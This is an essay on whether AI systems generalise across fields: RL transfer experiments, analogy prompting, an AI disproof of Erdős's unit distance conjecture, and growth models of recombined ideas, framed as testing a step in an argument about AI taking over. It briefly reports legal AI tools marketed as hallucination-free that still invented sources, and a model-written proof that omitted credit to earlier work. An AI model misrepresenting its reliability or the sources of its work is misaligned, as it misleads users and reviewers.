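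Reynolds accepts that correlated scores are better evidence of general ability than a count of subjects. Researchers can also extend a conclusion step by step, either by changing the conditions that a narrower explanation depends on or by directly testing the task they care about. But success in many domains doesn't by itself establish success in every other domain. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as designed in a way that kept them free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources). A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

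This is awkward for the second step of the argument, which is about the fields that nobody thought to test.

### Training in one field and testing in others

In the training experiments, researchers take an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and train it by reinforcement learning on problems from one field, with answers that a program can check. They compare the model's scores in several fields before and after. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 5,000 problems from each of four fields. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to each score.

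| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

The logic problems were all of one type, in which the solver works out which characters are lying. Training on them raised the model's maths score almost as much as training on maths did. Training on maths helped far less with logic, and only training on the same type of logic problem brought the model close to a perfect score there.

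Some of this improvement may not be transfer of reasoning. The science test offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Before training, the model scored only 8 to 11%, probably because it often failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. It scored 20% after training on maths and 22% after logic, which is still worse than guessing, so it may just have learned to finish its answers and put them in the right place. Training on puzzles raised the score to 29%, which is slightly stronger evidence that puzzles helped with the science.

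*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The models got better at maths, code and science after training in other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks. Within maths and code, training in other fields raised scores most on the easier tests and only a little on the hard ones.

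Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, where models see a lot of maths, code and science. Reinforcement learning in any field might then bring out knowledge that a model already has. They cite a finding that some Qwen models get better at maths even when the training rewards random or wrong answers. Such rewards don't teach maths, so the improvement probably comes from what the models already knew. But for the less familiar tasks, training seems to teach something new. On one kind of logic puzzle, their models trained on all six fields could solve problems that the original models didn't solve even with many attempts.

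Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains across domains in *REASONING GYM*. They wrote programs that generate endless new problems of over 100 types, then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on one category at a time. Training on algorithms, such as sorting and searching, raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, although the model remained very poor at games. A few effects were slightly negative. Training on algebra, for instance, lowered the score on coloured-grid puzzles by about 2 points.

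### Law, medicine and the limits of transfer

Algebra, algorithms and logic have exact rules and definite answers, but an AI system that could take over would also need to be good at subjects that have neither. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included tests of law, medicine and finance in *Breaking Barriers*. They first compared 18 existing open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to their versions before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the models scored on average 2.9 percentage points higher in the fields they had trained on and 3.2 points lower in other fields.

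The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Only 10 of the 18 models improved in their own fields, and 6 improved outside them. Three models that lost more than 20 points outside their fields account for the whole average loss, and the other 15 gained about 1 point on average. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points at coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a version with 14 billion weights gained about 25 points both at coding and elsewhere. Someone who tested only the smaller version would have reached the opposite conclusion about transfer from someone who tested only the larger one.

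The scoring is a problem here too. After training on finance, one model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on a medical benchmark whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would get about a third right, so both scores probably measure trouble with the format more than knowledge of medicine.

Hu and colleagues then ran a cleaner experiment. They trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from maths, code or subjects that rely on broad knowledge. Maths training helped with code but not with the knowledge subjects, and code training significantly lowered scores on the knowledge subjects. Training on the knowledge subjects improved maths but, oddly, not other knowledge tasks. The researchers think that law, finance and medicine have too little reasoning in common for practice in one to help with another. That would be evidence against far transfer, though a model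 this small may also lack the medical and legal facts that better reasoning would draw on.

Making a model larger does not seem to be enough to spread improvement from one domain to others. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 maths problems. The models got better at other maths tests, from school problems to competitions, but their scores in coding and science hardly changed. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse as training went on.

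Training a model in one field can also make it worse in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. Training on maths first and science second gave a science score of 41%, slightly better than science training alone. Training on the fields at the same time avoids much of this harm. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a model trained on six fields together did about as well as specialised models in each field, or better.

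The best evidence for transfer is a more recent experiment in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained two Qwen3 models to write and run short programs while solving maths problems. Although all the training problems were mathematical, the model with 4 billion weights improved from 27.5% to 42% on a science benchmark, and the one with 30 billion improved from 61.5% to 73% on a coding benchmark. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original models took these tests without being able to run programs. Access to the tool can't fully explain the gains, since it lowered the original models' scores on a hard maths test. But the training also included imitating a much larger model, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating that model rather than from practising maths.

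| Experiment | Billions of weights | What helped | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, controlled runs | 1.5 | Maths → code; knowledge subjects → maths | Maths or code → law, medicine and finance |
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | 7 and 32 | Other fields → maths, code and science | Other fields → logic, program output and tables |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | 3 | Algorithms → algebra and geometry; games → algebra | Algebra → grid puzzles; logic → games |
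| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 | Maths → other maths tests | Maths → code, science and logic |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 | Science, logic and puzzles → maths; puzzles → science | Maths or science → puzzles |
| Cheng, Zhang and colleagues | 4 and 30 | Maths with a programming tool → science and code | No failures among the three tests |

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the starting models. Yang and colleagues began with a model straight from pretraining, which hadn't yet learned to work through problems in steps and answer in a set format. Practice in any field could teach it that, and the benefit would show up in every other field. The model in Hu and colleagues' controlled runs could already reason at length, so it had less to gain in this way. When they repeated the maths training with an ordinary 3-billion-weight Llama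 model, it gained 1.4 points outside maths, whereas their main model had lost 1.8.

The choice of problems also matters. Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled the collection that Tan and colleagues used, and filtered it to keep mainly hard problems. When they compared training on the filtered and unfiltered maths problems, the harder set raised scores on a maths competition by 6 points but lowered scores on a benchmark of short programs by 9. Tan and colleagues used the same programming benchmark, so the filtering may partly explain why they saw no transfer to code. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also kept whichever version of each model had the best average across all their tests, which favours models whose skills spread.

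Tan and colleagues also trained models straight from pretraining but found almost no gains in code or science, so their results still don't fully fit this explanation.

General working methods seem to carry over most reliably. Breaking a problem into steps, answering in a readable form and checking a calculation with a program are useful in almost any technical subject. Thorndike and Woodworth's common-elements theory would predict roughly this, since the two tasks share those steps even when their subject matter differs. None of the experiments shows a model gaining a command of law by learning mathematics.

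### From small models to the largest ones

All of these results come from models far smaller and weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, and results from small models can be misleading, as they were in McGovern and colleagues' story-matching test. A larger model may store knowledge in a form that lets it apply more of what it learns in one field to another.

The training experiments show little sign of this as models get larger. Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues found that as models got larger, their gains grew more in the fields they were trained on than in other fields. But 72 billion weights is a modest size, and the researchers used thousands of problems from a few fields, whereas leading developers train on far more varied material. Training on a hundred fields might teach a model something general that training on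 one does not. None of these experiments tested that. A test would require leaving a whole field out of a frontier model's training, and outsiders can't easily check that a field is missing because they don't know what the training data contained.

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities learned in pretraining, a model pretrained on text about nearly everything could improve in many fields after training in a few, including some that its developers never intended to improve. Manipulation is a worrying candidate because the internet has plenty of text about it. But abilities that people have written little about, such as the practical skills of a laboratory technician, would probably need their own training. The transfer argument is therefore more plausible for abilities that people have written about at length than for new ones.

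### Strange intelligence

An AI system can be very capable overall, and even superhuman in one area, yet make errors that hardly any person would make, sometimes within the same subject. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence". GPT-5.2 Pro answered about 93% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while the standard GPT-5.2 never recognised the pulleys in the coloured-grid puzzles of ARCANA. People's abilities come in familiar combinations, so we assume that someone who can do advanced physics can also follow a simple diagram.

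Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, and that reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices about what to count. The general factor summarises whichever benchmarks people happened to include and gives little information about a model's worst gaps, so it isn't a counterexample. On their view, a system can make a silly mistake and still have outstanding general ability, while an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't show that it has abilities beyond that kind.

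This makes it harder to judge from everyday experience how dangerous a system is. A chatbot's failure at a child's puzzle doesn't show that it couldn't break into a bank's computers, because the two skills need not go together. Bostrom's version of the argument requires superhuman skill at only a few strategic tasks, and a system could have those skills while being very bad at problems about pulleys. A system could also plan very well and then fail at a trivial step on which the whole plan depends.

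## Have AI systems made discoveries by joining distant fields?

Discoveries are a harder test of the argument's second step than analogies or logic puzzles with known answers, because no training text can contain a result that nobody has found. They also test whether a model can notice a connection by itself, which the students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments found much harder than using one.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

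The classic discovery of this kind came from a person, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 he compared two sets of medical papers. One was about fish oil, which thins the blood and makes platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to tighten. The other was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood to the fingers and toes. People with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that tighten too readily. The two sets of papers did not cite each other, and Swanson was the first to suggest in print that fish oil might help. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease.

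The reasoning was short:

fish oil → thinner blood; thinner blood → fewer attacks; so fish oil → fewer attacks

This is recombination without an analogy. Anyone who knew both literatures could have made the link, but hardly anyone knew both. A language model's training data covers both, along with most of the rest of medicine.

### Patel's question and Gwern's loop

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why AI systems that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. The blog Marginal Revolution reproduced his question in *Dwarkesh’s Question*. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked.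 He later became less sure, and wrote that Patel had not heard a good answer.

The writer Gwern Branwen suggested an explanation in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). Like Byrnes, Branwen points out that models don't learn from what they work out while being used, and knows of nobody with comparable amnesia who produced major new ideas. Models also do nothing between tasks, while people's minds keep working in the background and occasionally produce an idea about something they haven't considered for years. Branwen guesses that the brain keeps retrieving pairs of memories, looks for a link between them, and brings the rare interesting link to consciousness.

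A developer could build something similar for a language model:

1. Pick two pieces of text at random from a large store.
2. Ask a model for a connection that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a problem that both fields share.
3. Ask a model to act as a critic and score the idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best ideas to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with others.

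The loop depends on ideas being easier to judge than to produce. Almost all of its output would be worthless, and a store of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs. Searching only related items would take less computation, but the most unlikely pairs may be the most valuable. Branwen's rough upper estimate is that daydreaming would make a model 20 times as expensive to run, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight. A long search might also find ideas that the critic wrongly accepts, so Branwen wonders whether someone outside the loop would have to review ideas before they enter the store.

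People can also mistake a search of the literature for a discovery. Smithsonian Magazine recounts how Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution.

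### The unit distance problem

A much better answer to Patel came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs.

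Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains how with small cases. If the grid spacing is a fifth of a unit, points five steps apart are one unit apart. By Pythagoras's theorem, a point a steps across and b steps up is at that distance when a² + b² = 25. Both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4² equal 25, so once we count every direction, a point has 12 neighbours at unit distance instead of 4. If the squared distance is 65, both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² work, and each point has 16 such neighbours. Points near the edge of the grid have fewer, because some of their neighbours would fall outside it.

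| Squared distance, in grid steps | Neighbours at unit distance | Pairs in a 16 × 16 grid | Pairs in a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 | 19,800 |
| 25 | 12 | 976 | 56,248 |
| 65 | 16 | 912 | 72,144 |
| 1,105 | 32 | 0 | 98,176 |

The best choice depends on the size of the grid. In the small one, 65 is already slightly worse than 25, and with 1,105 every neighbour falls outside. Erdős balanced the two effects and showed that a well-chosen grid has about

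n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. Nobody could prove it. The best upper bound, from 1984, allows as many as n^(4/3) pairs, up to a constant factor.

### From one number system to many

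The link to number theory comes from treating the point (a, b) as the single number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers Gaussian integers when a and b are whole. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among them:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Since 65 is 5 × 13, we can find its neighbours by taking one factor from each pair:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

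These are the neighbours at (4, 7) and (8, −1). Taking the other factor of 5 gives two more, and rotating all four by quarter turns gives 16. Including 17, the next prime that splits, makes 32 neighbours at a squared distance of 1,105. Erdős's construction gains so little because each new prime doubles the number of neighbours, but the primes that split keep getting larger, and so does the distance.

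OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of richer number systems, called number fields. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof and gave a simpler version. In a suitable field, one ordinary prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair, and f can be as large as we like. The same small prime then provides more and more choices. If each pair offers k + 1 options, there are (k + 1)^f combinations in all. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number in the field, but they fall into h classes, where h is a quantity called the class number. The fullest class must contain at least

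(k + 1)^f ÷ h

combinations, and comparing its members with one another gives at least that many numbers of size exactly 1.

In most sequences of fields, h grows so fast that it cancels the gain. The field's discriminant, which measures how thinly its whole numbers are spread, can also grow fast enough to cancel it. The model avoided both problems by using infinite class field towers, sequences of fields in which h and the discriminant grow by at most a fixed factor each time f goes up by one. Number theorists have known since the 1960s that such towers exist.

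The last step returns to the plane. Every number in one of these fields has f coordinates, each of them a complex number, so the field's whole numbers form a kind of grid in a space of many dimensions. The construction takes the grid points inside a box and keeps only one coordinate of each, which is a point in the plane. Numbers of size 1 in these fields have size 1 in every coordinate. Two grid points that differ by such a number are therefore exactly one unit apart in the plane, and since the step between them is short, many such pairs fit inside the box. There are at most A^f points and at least about B^f pairs, and a suitable choice of k makes B larger than A. It follows that

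number of pairs ≥ about n^(log B ÷ log A)

where the exponent is greater than 1 and, unlike Erdős's, does not shrink as f grows.

The model did not calculate the exponent. In the example that Alon and colleagues work through, it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within a day, Sawin raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). By June, contributors to the forum MathOverflow had reported exponents above 1.036, according to Emmerich's *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). The upper bound is still 4/3. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online record of the bounds, notes that Sawin also showed this method can't go beyond about 1.243.

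The improvement appears only with enormous numbers of points. Even n^1.014 doesn't reach 2n until n is about 3 × 10²¹. Understanding AI drew a small pattern built in a similar way. Its 1,345 points make 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in an ordinary grid of 1,296 points.

### How large a leap was it?

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model produced the proof in one attempt, with no hint that number fields might help. The analogy experiments distinguish noticing a connection from applying it, and the model did both. The result is at least very close to the kind of unprompted, useful analogy that Holyoak said no AI had yet found.

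The two fields were closer together than a tumour and a fortress, though. Erdős's grid was already an application of number theory, because the Gaussian integers are the whole numbers of a simple number field. The model generalised his construction, a step Gentner would class as closer to abstraction than to analogy. Other mathematicians had already used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres densely in spaces of many dimensions. Using them for points in a plane was new, and it surprised experts in both fields.

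Several of the nine mathematicians who wrote the commentary tried to explain why nobody had found the proof before. Bloom thinks a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about class field towers to build the right ones. Sawin adds that the obvious first attempt is misleading. A mathematician who picks one richer field and takes larger and larger pieces of it gets exactly Erdős's bound, whichever field it is, and this result gives no reason to think that changing the field at every step would help.

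Jacob Tsimerman, who came closest, had looked for a counterexample with a varying family of fields but kept their degree bounded. He considered letting the degree increase but was put off because such constructions are complicated, take a lot of time and often fail. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage in this kind of work because they can explore for longer without getting overwhelmed. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and reports that the model went through a vast range of ideas quickly, spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

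Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, at first misheard the news and believed that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would probably have required a major new idea, whereas a counterexample might come from trying many things. To make the difference more precise, he proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

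2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the known construction, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that this is a fairly short list and that some famous human proofs would need a much longer one. His formula also implies a limit on brute force. A system that can try a thousand times as many possibilities gains only about ten bits of hints, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To go much further, it would have to get better at guessing which hints to try. Gowers himself doesn't expect progress to stall.

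Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. Like most of Gick and Holyoak's students, the model could apply the idea once someone hinted at it. Cowen's joke now looks more plausible than when he began to doubt it, because people had been using a model that could disprove a famous conjecture, and nobody had asked it in the right way.

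OpenAI's stronger model solved the problem without the hint, but not every time. When the company reran it with different amounts of computing, it succeeded about half the time at the largest budget. That is too often to be a fluke, and five attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time if they were independent. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that people don't see all the times a model wrongly claims to have a proof. But a computer has confirmed this proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes the checked version, which runs to nearly 15,000 lines and assumes only two earlier theorems.

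Wood also believes that if the same nine experts had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But they had no reason to meet. If she is right, the model's advantage came less from depth of thought than from having the relevant expertise in one place and applying it to an unpromising idea. This is roughly what Hinton expects from a system that learns from every field, and it suggests that existing methods could produce more results.

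The model's paper did not properly credit earlier work, however. Alon and colleagues trace one step to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and another to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Wood notes that if a human had left out such work, colleagues would assume that the person didn't know it, but the model had in some sense been exposed to all of it. Missing credit also makes it harder to judge how original a machine's idea is, since readers have to work out which parts were already published.

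For the argument about catastrophe, the result is strong evidence that a general system can combine fields, but weak evidence that it can master one it never trained on. Geometry and number theory are both well represented in text, and developers commonly train general-purpose models on large numbers of mathematical problems. People at OpenAI also gave the system the question. Swanson had to think of his question about fish oil and Raynaud's before he could answer it, and Gwern's loop is meant to automate the search for such questions.

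### Which later results crossed fields?

Once one system had noticed the connection, people and other models could apply it to other problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, describes a counterexample to a conjecture about adding and multiplying the members of a set of real numbers. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) moved an older construction into number fields to settle a different question about distances. In November, *On ill-distributed $B_3$ and $B_4$ sets* (2026) drew on the same literature for a problem about sets of numbers, and its authors found their final proof in repeated exchanges with GPT-6 Astra.

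The method failed when Sawin tried it on two close relatives of the original problem, finding the fewest different distances n points can have and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. Both lack the relation that made the method work. Each useful prime contributes much less than it does in the original problem in the plane, too little to make up for what is lost in building the field.

Earlier in 2026, an amateur solved a different Erdős problem by putting it to a chatbot. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes the model's method as apparently new to problems of that type. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, commented that everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a slight wrong turn at the first move. This is another case of a model succeeding where people shared a habit, but a method can be new to a problem without coming from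 a distant field.

The best-known result of the autumn is harder to classify. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has to choose true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds, with at most three variables in each condition. The hypothesis stated that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found an algorithm that counts all the solutions in less than exponential time. The question and the answer both belong to computer science, so this result did not join distant fields in the obvious way that the geometry result did.

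A proof can still borrow its main idea from somewhere unexpected, and the borrowing is hard to detect in the finished text. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them there, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution. In the interview, which appears in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said he would rather a human had found the result and could explain it. OpenAI published part of the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem, which allowed Shankar to see where the crucial idea came in.

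Enter.co also reports that OpenAI released a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, about how waves spread out, on the same day. The proof settles two other famous conjectures too, but experts already knew that the three were linked. This is progress within a well-connected area, closer to near transfer than to far transfer. Solving very hard problems is a separate ability from joining distant fields, so a list of famous problems that AI has solved is much better evidence that it can solve hard problems than that it can join distant fields.

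The problems that AI systems attempt are also a biased sample. Daniel Litt observes that the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Erdős's problems are short, precise and easy to collect, and anyone can check a proposed answer against the question. Systems that work this way have less chance of finding connections that would raise a new question or that no list mentions.

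### Asking models for ideas from other fields

The simplest way to get new ideas from models that can join fields might be to ask for them. Shen and colleagues tried this on 50 biomedical research problems with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. One kind of prompt asked only for a solution, a second asked for a solution from another field, and a third required an explicit analogy. For the analogy, the model listed the objects and relations in the problem, matched them with those of a problem in another field, and only then looked for a solution there.

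The first two prompts produced a lot of repetition. For each problem, the researchers collected 150 answers across the three models and calculated how many distinct answers these amounted to, from 1 if all were identical to 150 if all were unrelated. The plain prompt scored 5.8 and the request for another field only 8.3. The models also named just seven or eight different fields in 150 answers. The explicit analogy prompt raised the score to about 16 and produced over three times as many fields.

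Another language model then judged whether the solutions were new, by comparing them with published work.

| Share of solutions judged new | Plain prompt | Asked for another field | Explicit analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 38% | 69% |

Human judges also found the solution from an analogy more novel 78% of the time when comparing it with the one from a simple request for another field. They considered the analogy-based solutions a reasonable approach 67% of the time. The second and third prompts both used two calls to the model, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference.

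The repetition makes it less likely that running a model thousands of times would make up for missed analogies. If most runs return to the same few ideas, extra runs add little. Making the model describe the relations first seems to lead it to answers other than its usual ones, and costs only about two cents per problem.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the ideas worked. They picked one promising analogy for each of four problems and had a coding agent implement it.

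| Problem | Analogy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How cells respond to drugs | Consumers who react differently to the same economic policy | Error in predicting the spread of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 |
| Which cells are signalling to each other | A radio receiver picking a signal out of noise | Beat all 14 existing methods on one of two measures |
| How the two halves of a mouse's brain interact | Traffic in a communication network | About as good as the published method |
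| How well short strands of DNA or RNA work as drugs | Chess pieces whose value depends on their square | Best published results on 2 of 6 small datasets |

The first gain is the largest, nearly 13-fold, but it comes from one of the six datasets in a standard collection. The new method described the variety of responses much better than the old one and predicted the average about as accurately. The brain result is more a check that the borrowed method works than an improvement. The researchers didn't build the ideas from the simpler prompts, so the case studies can't show that the analogies were necessary. A good statistician might have tried some of these methods anyway, since separating signal from noise is a common task in many sciences.

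Liu and colleagues ran a test closer to Gwern's loop, because they chose the pairs at random. They asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for everyday products such as a car or a backpack. Half the ideas had to borrow a property from a random source, such as a cactus, a pickle or a symphony orchestra. The other half had to meet a need that existing products didn't. About a thousand other people then rated the ideas for originality from 1 to 5, without knowing which came from a machine.

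A random source raised people's average rating from 2.57 to 2.93. Without a source, the models already scored higher than people, and adding one gave them no overall benefit. Sources helped more when they were further from the product. For the two highest-rated models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, a source raised originality by 0.12 points in the more distant half of the pairs and by 0.24 in the most distant tenth. The researchers suggest that models can already reach moderately remote ideas by themselves, so only a very remote source helps.

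This fits Gwern's hunch that the most unlikely pairs are worth trying, but the gains are small and seem at odds with the large ones that Shen and colleagues found. The difference may be because Shen and colleagues let the model choose a field whose problems had the same structure, while Liu and colleagues gave it a field at random. The two teams also measured different things, and a set of ideas can become much more varied without the average idea seeming more original to a reader.

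The models transferred relations, in line with structure mapping, while the people mostly transferred surface features. When asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested green paint with bumps. Models were more likely to suggest features such as tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches and prevent rust. For a backpack inspired by a cactus, people added thorns to deter thieves, and a model added fine spines that collect water from the air. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 ideas by hand, and the people were online volunteers who may not have tried very hard, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an engineer would do. It does suggest that the surface similarities that mislead people need not mislead a model in the same way.

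However, originality alone is a poor guide to value. Across the study's ideas, the more original ones were usually rated much less feasible (a correlation of −0.74), and raters' willingness to invest depended far more on usefulness than on originality. One of the most original human ideas was a desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. A loop that rewards surprising combinations will produce many ideas like this, so it needs a reliable way to reject them. A computer can check a formal proof in mathematics, but in other fields someone usually has to run an experiment, as doctors did with fish oil three years after Swanson proposed it.

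## Would joining fields make progress accelerate?

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that a general AI system can get a valuable result by joining two fields. The third step of the argument also requires such results to come fast enough to bring a rapid rise in power. They might, because a system that knows every field has far more pairs of ideas to try than any specialist, and each success gives it more to combine. Economists have modeled this process to explain long-run growth, and their models can produce explosive, steady or slowing growth, depending on a few assumptions.

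### Why the supply of ideas stops mattering

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treated new ideas as recombinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the economics of innovation, illustrates this with simple arithmetic. Its example assumes that researchers test every pair from a stock of 100 ideas and that 1% of the pairs work. They add the successes to the stock, then test all the pairs that have become possible.

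| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | New ideas that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds, and then the sixth round produces eight times as many ideas as existed before it. If each test costs $1 million, the sixth round would cost less than a tenth of the US economy's annual output in 2020, and the seventh would cost about seven times that year's entire output. From then on, there are always more promising pairs than anyone can afford to test, so growth depends on the research budget. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than our ability to generate them.

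Progress doesn't seem to have accelerated in recent history. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) cites figures for US total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. This productivity grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 0.40% a year between 2004 and 2014, although the number of researchers had risen exponentially.

### How good is the best idea?

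*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) assumes that ideas vary in value and that people use only the best one for each purpose. Just counting the ideas that work would treat a candle and a light bulb as equal successes. Most combinations are worth little. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream when his colleague Paul Romer presented calculations of how many are possible.

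Suppose that the values have an exponential tail:

share of ideas worth more than x = e^(−x/θ)

The scale θ measures how slowly good ideas thin out. Each extra θ of value makes an idea about 2.7 times rarer. After M tests, the best idea so far is typically one that only about one idea in M would beat, so

M × e^(−x/θ) ≈ 1, which gives x ≈ θ ln M

With 1,000 ingredients there are 499,500 possible pairs. The natural logarithm of that number is 13.1, so the best pair is worth about 13.1θ. Doubling the ingredients to 2,000 gives about four times as many pairs but raises the value of the best one only to about 14.5θ. If researchers could try subsets of any size, the same doubling would raise the number of combinations from 2^1,000 to 2^2,000 and the value of the best one from about 693θ to 1,386θ.

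The second case is Jones's main result. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year and researchers can consider every subset, the best idea improves by the same percentage. The number of combinations grows extremely fast, but better ones become harder to find at a rate that cancels this out. Even this very generous assumption therefore produces only steady growth. Progress would accelerate if the growth rate of ingredients itself rose.

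No one can test 2^1,000 combinations. Just 266 ingredients have about as many subsets as there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones's result requires a way to skip nearly all combinations. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought inventors do this, because sterile combinations never enter their minds. *LLM Daydreaming* describes a way to reach large combinations with fewer trials, by storing each useful pair and combining it with something else later. This misses only combinations whose parts aren't useful until all of them are present.

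If each test does take resources, an AI system that cuts the resources per test by a factor of 100 allows 100 times as many tests. That adds θ ln 100, or about 4.6θ, to the value of the best idea. This large gain happens once, and adding another 4.6θ requires another hundredfold increase in testing.

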